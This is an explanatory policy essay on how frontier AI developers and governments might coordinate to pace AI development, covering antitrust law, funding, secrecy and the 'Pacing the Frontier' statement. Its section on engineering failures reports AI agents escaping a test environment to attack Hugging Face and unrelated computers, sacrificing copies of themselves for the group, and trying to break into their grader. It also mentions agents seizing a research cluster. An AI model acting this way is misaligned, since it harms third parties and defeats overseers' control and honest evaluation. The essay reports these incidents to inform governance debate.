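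Congress could put such a rule into law. In June 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic was releasing a legislative proposal on testing frontier models, but Congress has not passed such a law. California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, ITPro reported. A court can make a company produce documents that an invited evaluator never sees, but lawsuits can take years and mostly concern harm that has already happened.

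The European Commission already has more direct powers. Since August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate the model itself and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. An international body with no such powers could rely on the Commission's. The International Civil Aviation Organization, for example, sets safety standards but cannot ground an aircraft. The US aviation regulator checks whether other countries enforce those standards. If a country doesn't, the regulator stops its airlines from adding flights to the United States. Mexico's airlines were under this restriction from 2021 to 2023.

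The body the scientists propose could write containment standards, and the Commission could enforce them in the same way. American and Chinese companies would have to comply if they wanted to sell in Europe. The standards would have less effect on a company that kept its best model to itself and used it to build the next one, because the Commission would have no product to withdraw.

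## Company secrecy, competition law and funding

When a company keeps its best model private, the scientists who understand that model usually stay at the company. A joint body therefore has to recruit from the companies it may want to slow down. It also depends on them for models to study and permission to publish.

*Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) reported that no university could build a frontier system on a par with industry's. Companies produced 51 notable models in 2023, and universities produced 15. Meta announced it would buy 350,000 advanced chips in the same week that Princeton announced it would buy 300. Research scientists at companies such as Meta earned about $335,000 a year, three times as much as the average American computer science professor. In 2011 new AI PhDs were equally likely to go into industry or to a university,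 but in 2020 nearly 70 per cent went into industry. The paper was written for a Stanford institute that wants more public money for academic AI, but the gap is too large for that interest to affect the conclusion much. According to Stanford's AI Index, companies produced nearly 90 per cent of the notable models of 2024, so the gap has probably grown.

Universities can narrow the gap by sharing a large machine. Switzerland's national supercomputing centre gives academics the use of more than 10,000 advanced chips. A cluster of that size could finish the training run in the earlier example in 30 days, while Princeton's 300 chips would take 1,000 days. A joint body could repeat a fairly large training run on a national machine if everyone else gave up their access for a month, but it would still lack the companies' data and methods.

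Company scientists have that knowledge but usually can't share it, because their employers treat model weights (the numbers that training produces), training data, unpublished results and release plans as secrets. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back some papers on generative AI for six months to protect its lead. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused in 2024 although the shares made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the practice after Vox reported on it that May.

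A panel member with confidentiality obligations can explain published work but may have to stay silent about a relevant unpublished experiment. The other members can't tell whether that member is withholding something or has nothing to report.

### The Asilomar conference and its committee

Molecular biologists had more freedom to speak in the 1970s, when most of them worked in universities. They had just learned to make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a species of human gut bacteria. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and he postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on the riskiest experiments. They also asked the National Institutes of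 Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, to set up an advisory committee.

About 150 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to end the pause. One evening a group of lawyers warned them that a laboratory could be liable if an experiment made somebody ill, which seems to have focused their attention. The next day the participants agreed that more dangerous experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. Agreement was easier because the organisers had left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda.

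The NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee first met the day after the conference, and in June 1976 the NIH issued detailed guidelines. The first members were all scientists, but a political scientist and an ethicist soon joined them. In 1978 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, enlarged the committee to 25 and reserved at least a fifth of the seats for people who knew about subjects such as law, ethics and public health. Because the committee kept meeting after the four-day conference ended, it was able to relax the rules step by step as evidence suggested that most experiments were safer than the scientists had feared.

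The NIH is a funder, not a regulator, so it enforced the guidelines through its grants. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost several grants after he tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without the required approval. The NIH could not penalize companies this way if they took no NIH money. Congress considered more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978, some of which would have covered companies. None passed, partly because biologists who had come to see the work as less dangerous lobbied against them. Some companies voluntarily submitted their plans to the committee.

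Other authorities closed this gap. In 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines compulsory for every laboratory in the city. From 1978, Britain required private as well as public laboratories to notify the authorities of such work.

Companies produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and universities produced 15, so a condition on research grants would have reached the universities but missed the companies. Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists in public institutions had been able to speak freely at Asilomar, and that many of their successors worked for companies. To have the same control over AI developers, a government would have to attach conditions to something they want, such as defence contracts, or pass a law, as Cambridge did.

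### What AI companies tell each other

AI companies already have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the members agreed to tell each other about flaws in their models and safeguards, attempts to misuse the models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The public gets only technical reports on general practice. Felstead found very few details of how the exchange works, so outsiders can't tell how often members use it or whether anyone has changed a model as a result.

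Only companies that build frontier models can join the Frontier Model Forum, and its membership in November 2025 included neither xAI nor any Chinese developer. The Forum also runs an AI Safety Fund for independent researchers, which started with a little over $10 million, enough to buy about three racks of the newest chips.

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. The models were already public, so the findings came too late to affect their release. Felstead hopes clearer competition law will let companies go further.

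### How competition law treats an agreement

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Because a court first has to find an agreement, a company that slows AI development alone does not violate section 1. Two companies that watch each other and independently slow down probably don't either.

If the companies did agree, the court has to decide how to judge the agreement. Some kinds of agreement are illegal "per se", meaning that no justification can make them lawful. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, puts price fixing, dividing up markets, rigging bids and restricting output in this category. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

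The European Union's main rule, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, expressly covers agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". If the object of an agreement is to restrict competition, the European Commission does not have to prove that it had any effect. The companies can still defend the agreement by showing that it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition. Few agreements of this kind pass all four tests, but European law at least lets companies argue for an agreement that an American court might condemn without hearing their reasons.

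| Arrangement | Risk in the United States | Risk in the European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a safety finding | Low if the information is purely technical | Low if the information is purely technical |
| Adopting a common test | Moderate, usually under the rule of reason | Low if the test is open, transparent and optional |
| Agreeing to delay a release | High, and possibly illegal per se | High, though companies can offer a justification |

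A company that discovers a way around its safeguards can probably warn its rivals legally. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 statement in which the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise concerns. Including a release date or a pricing plan in the warning would be riskier, because it could help rivals coordinate. Felstead notes that access to an unreleased model might let a competitor infer such details.

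A shared test is also usually lawful, but companies can use one against a competitor. In the 1980s, American makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used fire-safety code. They packed the annual meeting of the association that published the code with about 230 new members, who voted the plastic product down. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against them in 1988. An AI company that helps write a test can similarly influence whether a rival's model passes, as *The “Safety” Cartel* warned in the commentary newsletter AI Central in July 2026. Outside scientists and policy researchers on the committee that writes the test would make this harder. The European Commission's guidelines favour voluntary standards, but a test that companies can ignore does little to slow a race.

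Agreeing to delay a release is the riskiest arrangement because the companies are promising each other to reduce or postpone output. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' rule against competitive bidding. The engineers had argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Court replied that a defence can't rest on the claim that competition itself is unreasonable. Defending a joint delay on safety grounds sounds uncomfortably similar to the engineers' argument.

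A European case shows where cooperation between engineers can become illegal. BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group met regularly to develop systems that clean diesel exhaust, and agreed not to clean it better than the law required. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* puts the resulting fines at about $1 billion. The European Commission told the carmakers that some of their cooperation was acceptable, including a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid and joint work on software. AI companies could more easily argue that a delay benefits consumers, because it would hold back a possible danger rather than a safety improvement.

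### Pausing together

Felstead examines four designs for a coordinated pause, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023:

- Each developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure but without any commitment. This is probably lawful.
- Developers sign a contract to pause when any of their models fails a test. A court might well treat this as a per se illegal limit on output.
- Each developer makes a separate agreement with the same auditor and promises to pause if the auditor reports a failure anywhere. The promises still link one company's output to another's failure, but an independent auditor and objective tests might persuade a court to use the rule of reason.
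- A law requires the pause, in which case companies that obey it do not violate antitrust law.

METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI and could become such an auditor, but neither company has promised to pause in response to what METR finds at the other.

Lawyers disagree about how far competition law lets the companies coordinate. Clubic quotes David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and favour competition. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, thinks the companies created their own legal problem by talking about slowing down. He says they could have proposed joint safety protocols and treated any delay as a consequence. This is probably sound legal advice, but the protocols would slow the race only if they did cause a delay.

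On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of paying customers across the country. They allege that the companies agreed on 12 September to slow down, when Dario Amodei published his essay and three rivals publicly endorsed it (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). The plaintiffs don't object to any company slowing down alone (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

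Praising an essay is weak evidence of a binding deal. The subscribers may also struggle to prove a loss. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a separate case in which a judge dismissed claims that Google had stifled innovation in search, because the consumers had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have existed. Still, even a weak suit costs money to defend, and successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. These plaintiffs also cite the July statement by employees who asked the government to support a slowdown, so scientists at other companies may now hesitate to sign similar statements.

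### Exemptions, guidance and sponsorship

Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and did not need a waiver to do so, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

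Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, is suspicious of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, because the two together could protect them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, made a similar complaint. When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of antitrust experts about an exemption for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed it but thought official guidance would help. Their opposition is notable because the Chamber is a business lobby. One expert recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

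Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a limited exemption for companies that share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, or Chinese attempts to extract data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* relayed a report that the proposal had been added to the annual defence bill. The exemption would mainly protect information sharing, which needs protection least. An older law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, goes slightly further by requiring courts to judge joint research and standard-setting under the rule of reason. It also lets participants who notify the government limit damages to the actual loss. But it excludes agreements that restrict distribution, so Felstead suggests amending it to allow short, reviewable pauses after a specific safety finding.

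Guidance is quicker than legislation, though it cannot stop customers from suing. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into new ones in February 2026 (DLA Piper, *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines*, 2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market group, asked the agencies to cover AI safety specifically. Restoring the old text would not help the largest developers much, because its presumption that cooperation was lawful applied only when the partners held no more than 20 per cent of a market, or when at least three independent research efforts competed with theirs. In the meantime, a company can ask the Justice Department for a letter about a particular plan, and Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, has offered to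 meet any frontier laboratory that has concerns.

Informal encouragement from officials does not make an agreement legal either. In 1940 American oil companies defended a scheme to prop up prices by arguing that government officials had known about it, and the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. AI companies should therefore not assume that the White House accord would protect a joint delay. In July the White House announced "Gold Eagle", a clearinghouse for cybersecurity problems that AI discovers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). This kind of sponsorship is safer because the clearinghouse deals only with technical threats.

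The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors that serve national defence, and it gives companies that keep to the approved terms a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Critics would dispute whether slowing AI serves national defence. A statute of the kind Amodei now wants would be a better basis for a delay than an antitrust exemption, because it would avoid that dispute and let a public agency decide the timing instead of the companies. Guidance is probably enough for shared findings and common tests.

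### Who pays

A joint body that avoids antitrust trouble still needs money. Taxpayers fund the British and American institutes. METR relies on donations and says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. Under the bill Anthropic proposed to Congress, companies might pay the salaries of the people who evaluate them, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*.

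Medicine has the most evidence on whether funding affects research findings. A 2017 Cochrane review found that industry-sponsored drug and device studies were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions than other studies. This doesn't prove that funding changed the conclusions, since companies may pay for trials they expect to succeed.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives better evidence of cause and effect. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random half of 473 plants, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

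AI has nothing comparable. Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla (2021) looked at computer science professors at four leading universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. This finding doesn't show whether the money changes what the professors write.

Disclosing company funding is the easiest remedy for conflicts of interest and possibly the weakest. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of jars of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. Policymakers may likewise discount a report too little after reading that a company paid for it.

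The Gujarat experiment suggests that a pooled fund would work better than letting companies choose and pay their own evaluators. AI companies could pay a compulsory fee to a public body, which would choose the evaluators and have other evaluators repeat part of their work. The Frontier Model Forum's fund also pools money, but its members can stop contributing. A compulsory pool would still not give evaluators more access to a company.

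### Careers

Joint work can also hurt a researcher's career. A report with 40 authors on how to verify a treaty counts for little with a promotion committee in either computer science or law. Klyman and colleagues want universities to change how they award credit and tenure so that large interdisciplinary teams are worth joining. Funders have a similar bias. Lindell Bromham and colleagues (2016) examined more than 18,000 applications to the Australian Research Council and found that proposals spanning more disciplines were less likely to be funded.

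Fellowships pay scientists and other technical specialists to work in government for a year or two. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in congressional offices since 1973 and now also places them in federal agencies. The Horizon Institute for Public Service does the same for specialists in AI and other new technologies. Politico criticised that programme in 2023 because much of its money came from Open Philanthropy, which had its own views on AI policy. A fund with several donors and a separate selection panel would reduce this concern.

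Secondments let experienced people keep their jobs but are expensive because of the pay gap. A company scientist paid a professor's salary would lose about $222,000 a year, based on the Stanford figures. Making up the difference for 100 scientists would cost $22 million a year, roughly the annual budget of the Office of Technology Assessment before it closed. Current pay at the leading AI companies is probably much higher than in the Stanford figures. If the companies covered the difference, the scientists would still depend on them for most of their income. A 1970 law already lets American agencies borrow staff from universities and many non-profits, but not from commercial companies.

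Seconded scientists also remain bound by their confidentiality agreements, so the body gains their judgement about what to measure but not their employers' results. If two rivals sent scientists, the body would need rules against exchanging release plans, because sharing them could create the antitrust problem the companies had hoped to avoid.

### Legal protection for people who speak

Outside researchers can find things that companies don't volunteer, but a company may close their accounts for breaking its terms of use. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test models in good faith and report flaws responsibly. More than 350 people signed a letter in support. The Justice Department had already told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law, but that policy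 doesn't prevent account closures or private lawsuits. Such protection helps researchers study models that the public can use, but not the unreleased models that matter most in a race to automate research.

Employees do see those models. Since January 2026, California has barred large developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger, and has required the companies to offer an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The law mainly protects staff whose job is to assess or manage these risks, so an engineer who comes across a problem while working on something else may not qualify.

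California's law is also of limited use to a joint body, because it protects only reports to public authorities and to people inside the company. A scientist who took the same evidence to an international panel would have no clear protection, and might breach export controls if the panel had foreign members. Legislators could name such a body as a lawful recipient for summaries of serious dangers, and require that technical details go only to a government office. They would first have to decide which dangers are serious enough to justify disclosing a company's confidential information.

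## Disagreement over risks and over the race itself

AI scientists and policy researchers disagree about which dangers are serious. Some expect people to lose control of AI systems within a few years, some worry more about surveillance, discrimination and lost jobs, and others think both groups exaggerate. A joint body that waited for them to agree might never start work, but it may not have to wait, because people can support the same measure for different reasons.

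### Agreement without shared reasons

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, writing about judges, called this an incompletely theorised agreement in 1995. Two judges may agree that the police needed a warrant to search a house, although one reasons from what the constitution's framers intended and the other from the value of privacy. They can decide the case and leave the theory unsettled, which saves time and lets each accept the result without giving up a conviction. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 rested on a similar agreement. The philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in a UNESCO study of the declaration's foundations, reported that people from opposed schools of thought could agree on a list of rights as long as nobody asked them why.

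Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, apply the idea to AI policy. They want researchers who study present harms, such as biased algorithms, to cooperate with researchers who worry about much more capable future systems. They recommend such an agreement when the disagreement looks intractable and the groups share an urgent practical problem. A disagreement may be intractable because nobody knows how to get the evidence that would settle it, or because there isn't time to argue it out.

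Rules on publishing research that others could misuse are one of their examples. One group might want such rules because criminals could exploit the research now, and the other because openness could become dangerous as AI advances. Both might also support limits on military AI and on disinformation. Systems that covertly shape what people believe worry one group because they could undermine citizens' independence today, and the other because they could let one generation impose its values on all later ones.

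Stix and Maas also think that public quarrels weaken a field. In 2003 Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley argued in print over whether molecular machines could build things atom by atom. Stix and Maas think the dispute deprived nanotechnology researchers of a chance to influence policy together. The evidence for this is thin, since nobody knows what a united field would have achieved.

They acknowledge that such agreements have drawbacks. People who agree without discussing their reasons don't know which new fact will split them, so the agreement may break without warning. A quick agreement may also cut short a discussion that would have led to a better policy. The worst outcome is a vague principle, such as "responsible AI development", that hides a conflict and doesn't require anyone to do anything.

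A British rule on embryo research avoided that vagueness. In 1984 a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that no laboratory keep a human embryo alive for more than 14 days. An inspector can apply that limit without having a view on when life begins. The committee's 16 members disagreed about the embryo's moral status, and three opposed all such research. Parliament nevertheless made the limit law in 1990, and it lasted for decades.

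### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the text. The signatories write that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than people's ability to control them, and that no company or country can easily slow down alone. They ask the US government to support international work on technical and institutional tools that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They don't ask anyone to slow down now. Nolan (2026) writes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools are for a slowdown "if it ever becomes necessary".

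The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved the list of signatories that evening in *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and the smaller developer Thinking Machines. Nearly a quarter of the signatories were anonymous. The total later passed 1,300.

Mowshowitz quotes an estimate that the signatories make up about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The statement is therefore good evidence of what many senior scientists will support in public, but not of what most employees think. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Axios' *AI labs face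 prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, so their employees were not defying management by signing it.

Seventy signatories left public comments, and some of them want very different things. The right-hand column below is an inference from their comments.

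| Signatory | Comment | What might end their support |
|---|---|---|
| Leo Gao, OpenAI | The race is deadly, and people must coordinate to slow it if they are to survive | Governments build the tools and never use them |
| Danny Sawyer, Google | Pacing is extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but a planned attempt would be better than a sudden one in a crisis | Governments slow AI before anyone has worked out how |
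| John Schulman, Thinking Machines | The statement helps everyone know that others see a possible need to coordinate; companies should start designing the mechanisms voluntarily | Companies wait for the government |
| Joshua Achiam, OpenAI | The idea deserves serious consideration, but he doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't be excessive | An agency gets very broad powers |
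| Dylan Moore, OpenAI | The United States should keep its edge and not slow down while competitors advance | The United States slows first to set an example |
| Luke Drago, Thinking Machines | Many proposals for a pause would put control of AI in a few hands | One company or government controls the tools |

Gao and Sawyer could work together for years on a reliable measure of automated research without agreeing on when to use it. If the measure reached the 55 per cent in the earlier threshold example, Gao would presumably want to slow down at once, while Sawyer would first want to know whether anyone had tested the plan.

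Schulman's reason for signing closely fits the assurance game, because each company's scientists can learn from a public list that many of their counterparts share their concern. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, hoped the same would become true of people in China and the United States. The statement can do little to bring that about, because the four employers with the most signatories are all American.

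### What a signature commits people to

The signatories did not promise to do anything. The text has no date, budget or trigger, and Lauren Deason of Meta commented that "much more clarity" was needed on what pacing means. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of training for Anthropic's Claude models, signed it, but his signature did not commit him to stop work on the next model. Signatories also cannot bind their employers. However, they can no longer say without embarrassment that such tools are unnecessary.

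Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accused the drafters of deliberate ambiguity. He suspects that ordinary readers will take "emerging risks" to mean break-ins like the one that had just happened at Hugging Face, while many signatories mean the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the ambiguity is deliberate but thinks it was worth accepting to get so many people to sign.

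He is probably right about a request to build tools. The Institute for Progress turned that request into a detailed research plan, so it passes Stix and Maas's test of leading to concrete action. The word "pace" does not yet pass that test. The statement also doesn't settle whether developers could still publish their models for anyone to download and modify. Simon Willison, a software developer, compared it with an open letter from the same month that defended this practice and that Anthropic did not sign. Somebody could sign both texts and discover the conflict only when a government drafted a rule.

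Fist, Khan and colleagues at the same institute are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks. Their later paper, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, is meant for people who share that doubt. It includes only measures that would be cheap or useful even if automated AI research never became dangerous, that would not put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage, and that governments would find hard to misuse. Better verification tools and more expert staff in government qualify. This is an incompletely theorised agreement with its conditions written down, which should make it less likely to break unexpectedly. But one of the paper's seven areas is extending the American lead over China, which no Chinese partner could endorse.

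### How governments have responded

The clearest official reactions came after Amodei's September essay, in which he asked for more than the employees had. Within three days President Trump had called fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. He also said "whoever wins AI, wins". China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the essay as fearmongering and the state-run Global Times called it a Cold War playbook, according to The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*.

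Amodei had given his reasons in full, including his wish to keep democracies ahead by tightening export controls. The July statement left such reasons out, which might have made it easier for Beijing to accept, but there is no sign that Beijing considered it. The two governments opened a dialogue and planned an incident channel later in September, but neither agreed to slow down.

American lawmakers have been more receptive. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead legislators behind three state AI laws called on the companies to work together on pacing. The employees had instead asked the government to act because companies could not.

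Congress could do more, but it probably couldn't override a presidential veto. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that the Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November. If every Democrat supported a pacing bill, four Republican senators would be enough to get it past a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans. Wiblin thinks Congress could more easily attach funding for CAISI, the American testing institute, to a budget or defence bill that the president can hardly refuse to sign.

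### Staying ahead instead of coordinating

Some people who take the dangers seriously think coordination is the wrong response. They want the most careful developer or country to get ahead and stay there. It could then give up some of its lead to work on safety and still finish first, without having to trust anyone. It could also shape the rules that others follow. Inspectors can't yet reliably check whether countries are keeping an AI agreement, so an honest country that signed one might lose the lead to a dishonest one. Anthropic makes this case in an essay about the United States and China in 2028, arguing that democracies must lead and that their main task is to avoid squandering the advantage in computing power they already have.

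The history of AI companies weakens the argument that a careful developer should race to take the lead. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they did not trust Google to develop advanced AI first. Several OpenAI staff then left and founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted more caution. Each group expected to be the careful leader, and the result was a three-way race between Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Governments also disagree about which of them is the responsible one.

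Trying to stay ahead also changes what the rival does. The New Indian Express describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which, under some conditions, a leader pauses while the country behind it sprints. The follower stops sprinting when it comes to believe a catastrophe would be more damaging, not when it has fewer chips. This is only a model, but if it holds, sharing evidence of danger with Beijing could do more for American safety than another round of export controls.

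A country may also be able to slow down without losing its lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind without learning from American advances. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, copy proven techniques and buy data once it gets cheaper. They would slow down too if they had fewer new American models to learn from.

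Suppose the United States were seven months ahead and worked at half speed for a year. If China continued at full speed, the lead would shrink to one month. If China worked at only three-quarters of its usual speed without new American work to copy, the lead would still be four months. How much China would actually slow down is uncertain, and American companies' efforts to stop the copying may already have changed it.

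These estimates make a moderate slowdown by one country look safer than supporters of racing usually assume. In September, The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quoted Amodei's view that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But a seven-month lead is too short for that, so anyone who agrees with him about the time needed has a strong reason to want an agreement as well as a lead.

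### Whether there is a race at all

Other critics think much of the harm comes from talk of a race. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of technology companies, argued in 2023 that industry uses the supposed race with China to resist regulation and antitrust enforcement. Verity Harding, who has directed the AI and Geopolitics Project at the University of Cambridge, rejects the idea that an AI arms race is inevitable. In *AI Needs You* (2024), she points to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit while still competing to reach the Moon.

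Such talk can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose developers A and B each see a 70 per cent chance that the other will hold back, which is just enough for both to hold back themselves. A year of speeches about winning lowers both estimates to 60 per cent. Both then race, and each can cite the other's racing as proof that the speeches were right.

Something similar happened with nuclear missiles in the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By September 1961, American intelligence had concluded from satellite photographs that the Soviet Union had no more than about 25 launchers for long-range missiles. The United States went ahead with its build-up anyway and eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union built many more of its own.

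It is also unclear what winning an AI race would achieve. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances matter too. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of these, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

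The critics' argument is weaker for companies. OpenAI said its September pause hurt it competitively, and it would have lost the same customers if nobody had used the word "race". China also has its own reasons to continue. The Brussels Times notes that China seems to be closing the gap in advanced models and is adding power plants much faster than the United States. In the version of the two-developer game where a lone racer gets 5, both developers race regardless of what they believe about each other.

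The criticism matters most in the assurance game, where the outcome depends on the players' beliefs. A joint body could respond by finding out what the supposed racers are doing, for instance how much Chinese and American companies spend on frontier training and how much on everyday applications. It should also be careful about its own publicity, because raising money by warning of a race with China could lower the trust it was meant to build.

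### Engineering failures

Yann LeCun, who did not sign the scientists' October letter, blames the recent incidents mainly on poor engineering. The details of the July attack on Hugging Face partly support him. The Decoder reports that OpenAI was testing models with reduced refusals on a hacking benchmark, and that the models reached the internet through a flaw in a proxy server. Cutting the connection completely would have prevented the attack. LeCun has long compared AI to jet engines, which became safe because engineers kept improving the design, not because governments negotiated limits first. A new international body could take years to create and might apply rules based on today's fears to systems that work quite differently.

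However, the flaw was a "zero-day", meaning that the people who could have fixed it did not know about it, so ordinary good practice would not have removed it. No one had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, either. According to The New Indian Express, METR also found that the agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed copies of themselves to help the group, and tried to break into the program that was grading them. A better barrier would stop the next attempt but leave the agents' reasons for attacking unexplained.

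An international body might help even if the problem is an engineering failure. Bad design and operation caused the Chernobyl disaster. Nuclear plant operators responded in 1989 by founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which sends engineers to review one another's plants. Competition can also cause engineering failures. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic, who signed the July statement although he doesn't think the current pace is dangerous, said he had seen competition push companies to cut corners on safety.

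LeCun's explanation is at least testable. If he is right, incidents should become rarer as companies improve their barriers, even while the models become more capable. If the models' goals are the problem, incidents should keep happening in new forms. Outsiders can't tell which is happening without a complete record of incidents, which they don't have. Wiblin wants Congress to question company staff under oath about one case, in which he says a swarm of agents took over an OpenAI research cluster and the public never got the full story. A shared registry of incidents would therefore help both LeCun and his opponents.

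### Who gave the experts authority

Even if the experts agreed, they would still be unelected. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the AI industry regulate itself and points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he wants to slow. Independent scientists have fewer conflicts of interest, at least when companies don't fund them, but they have no better claim to decide for everyone else.

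Researchers can estimate the chance that faster development ends in disaster, but how much risk to accept is a different kind of question, because delay also harms people. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Someone with such a disease might reasonably accept more risk than a healthy person who fears for her job, and no expert can show that either of them is wrong.

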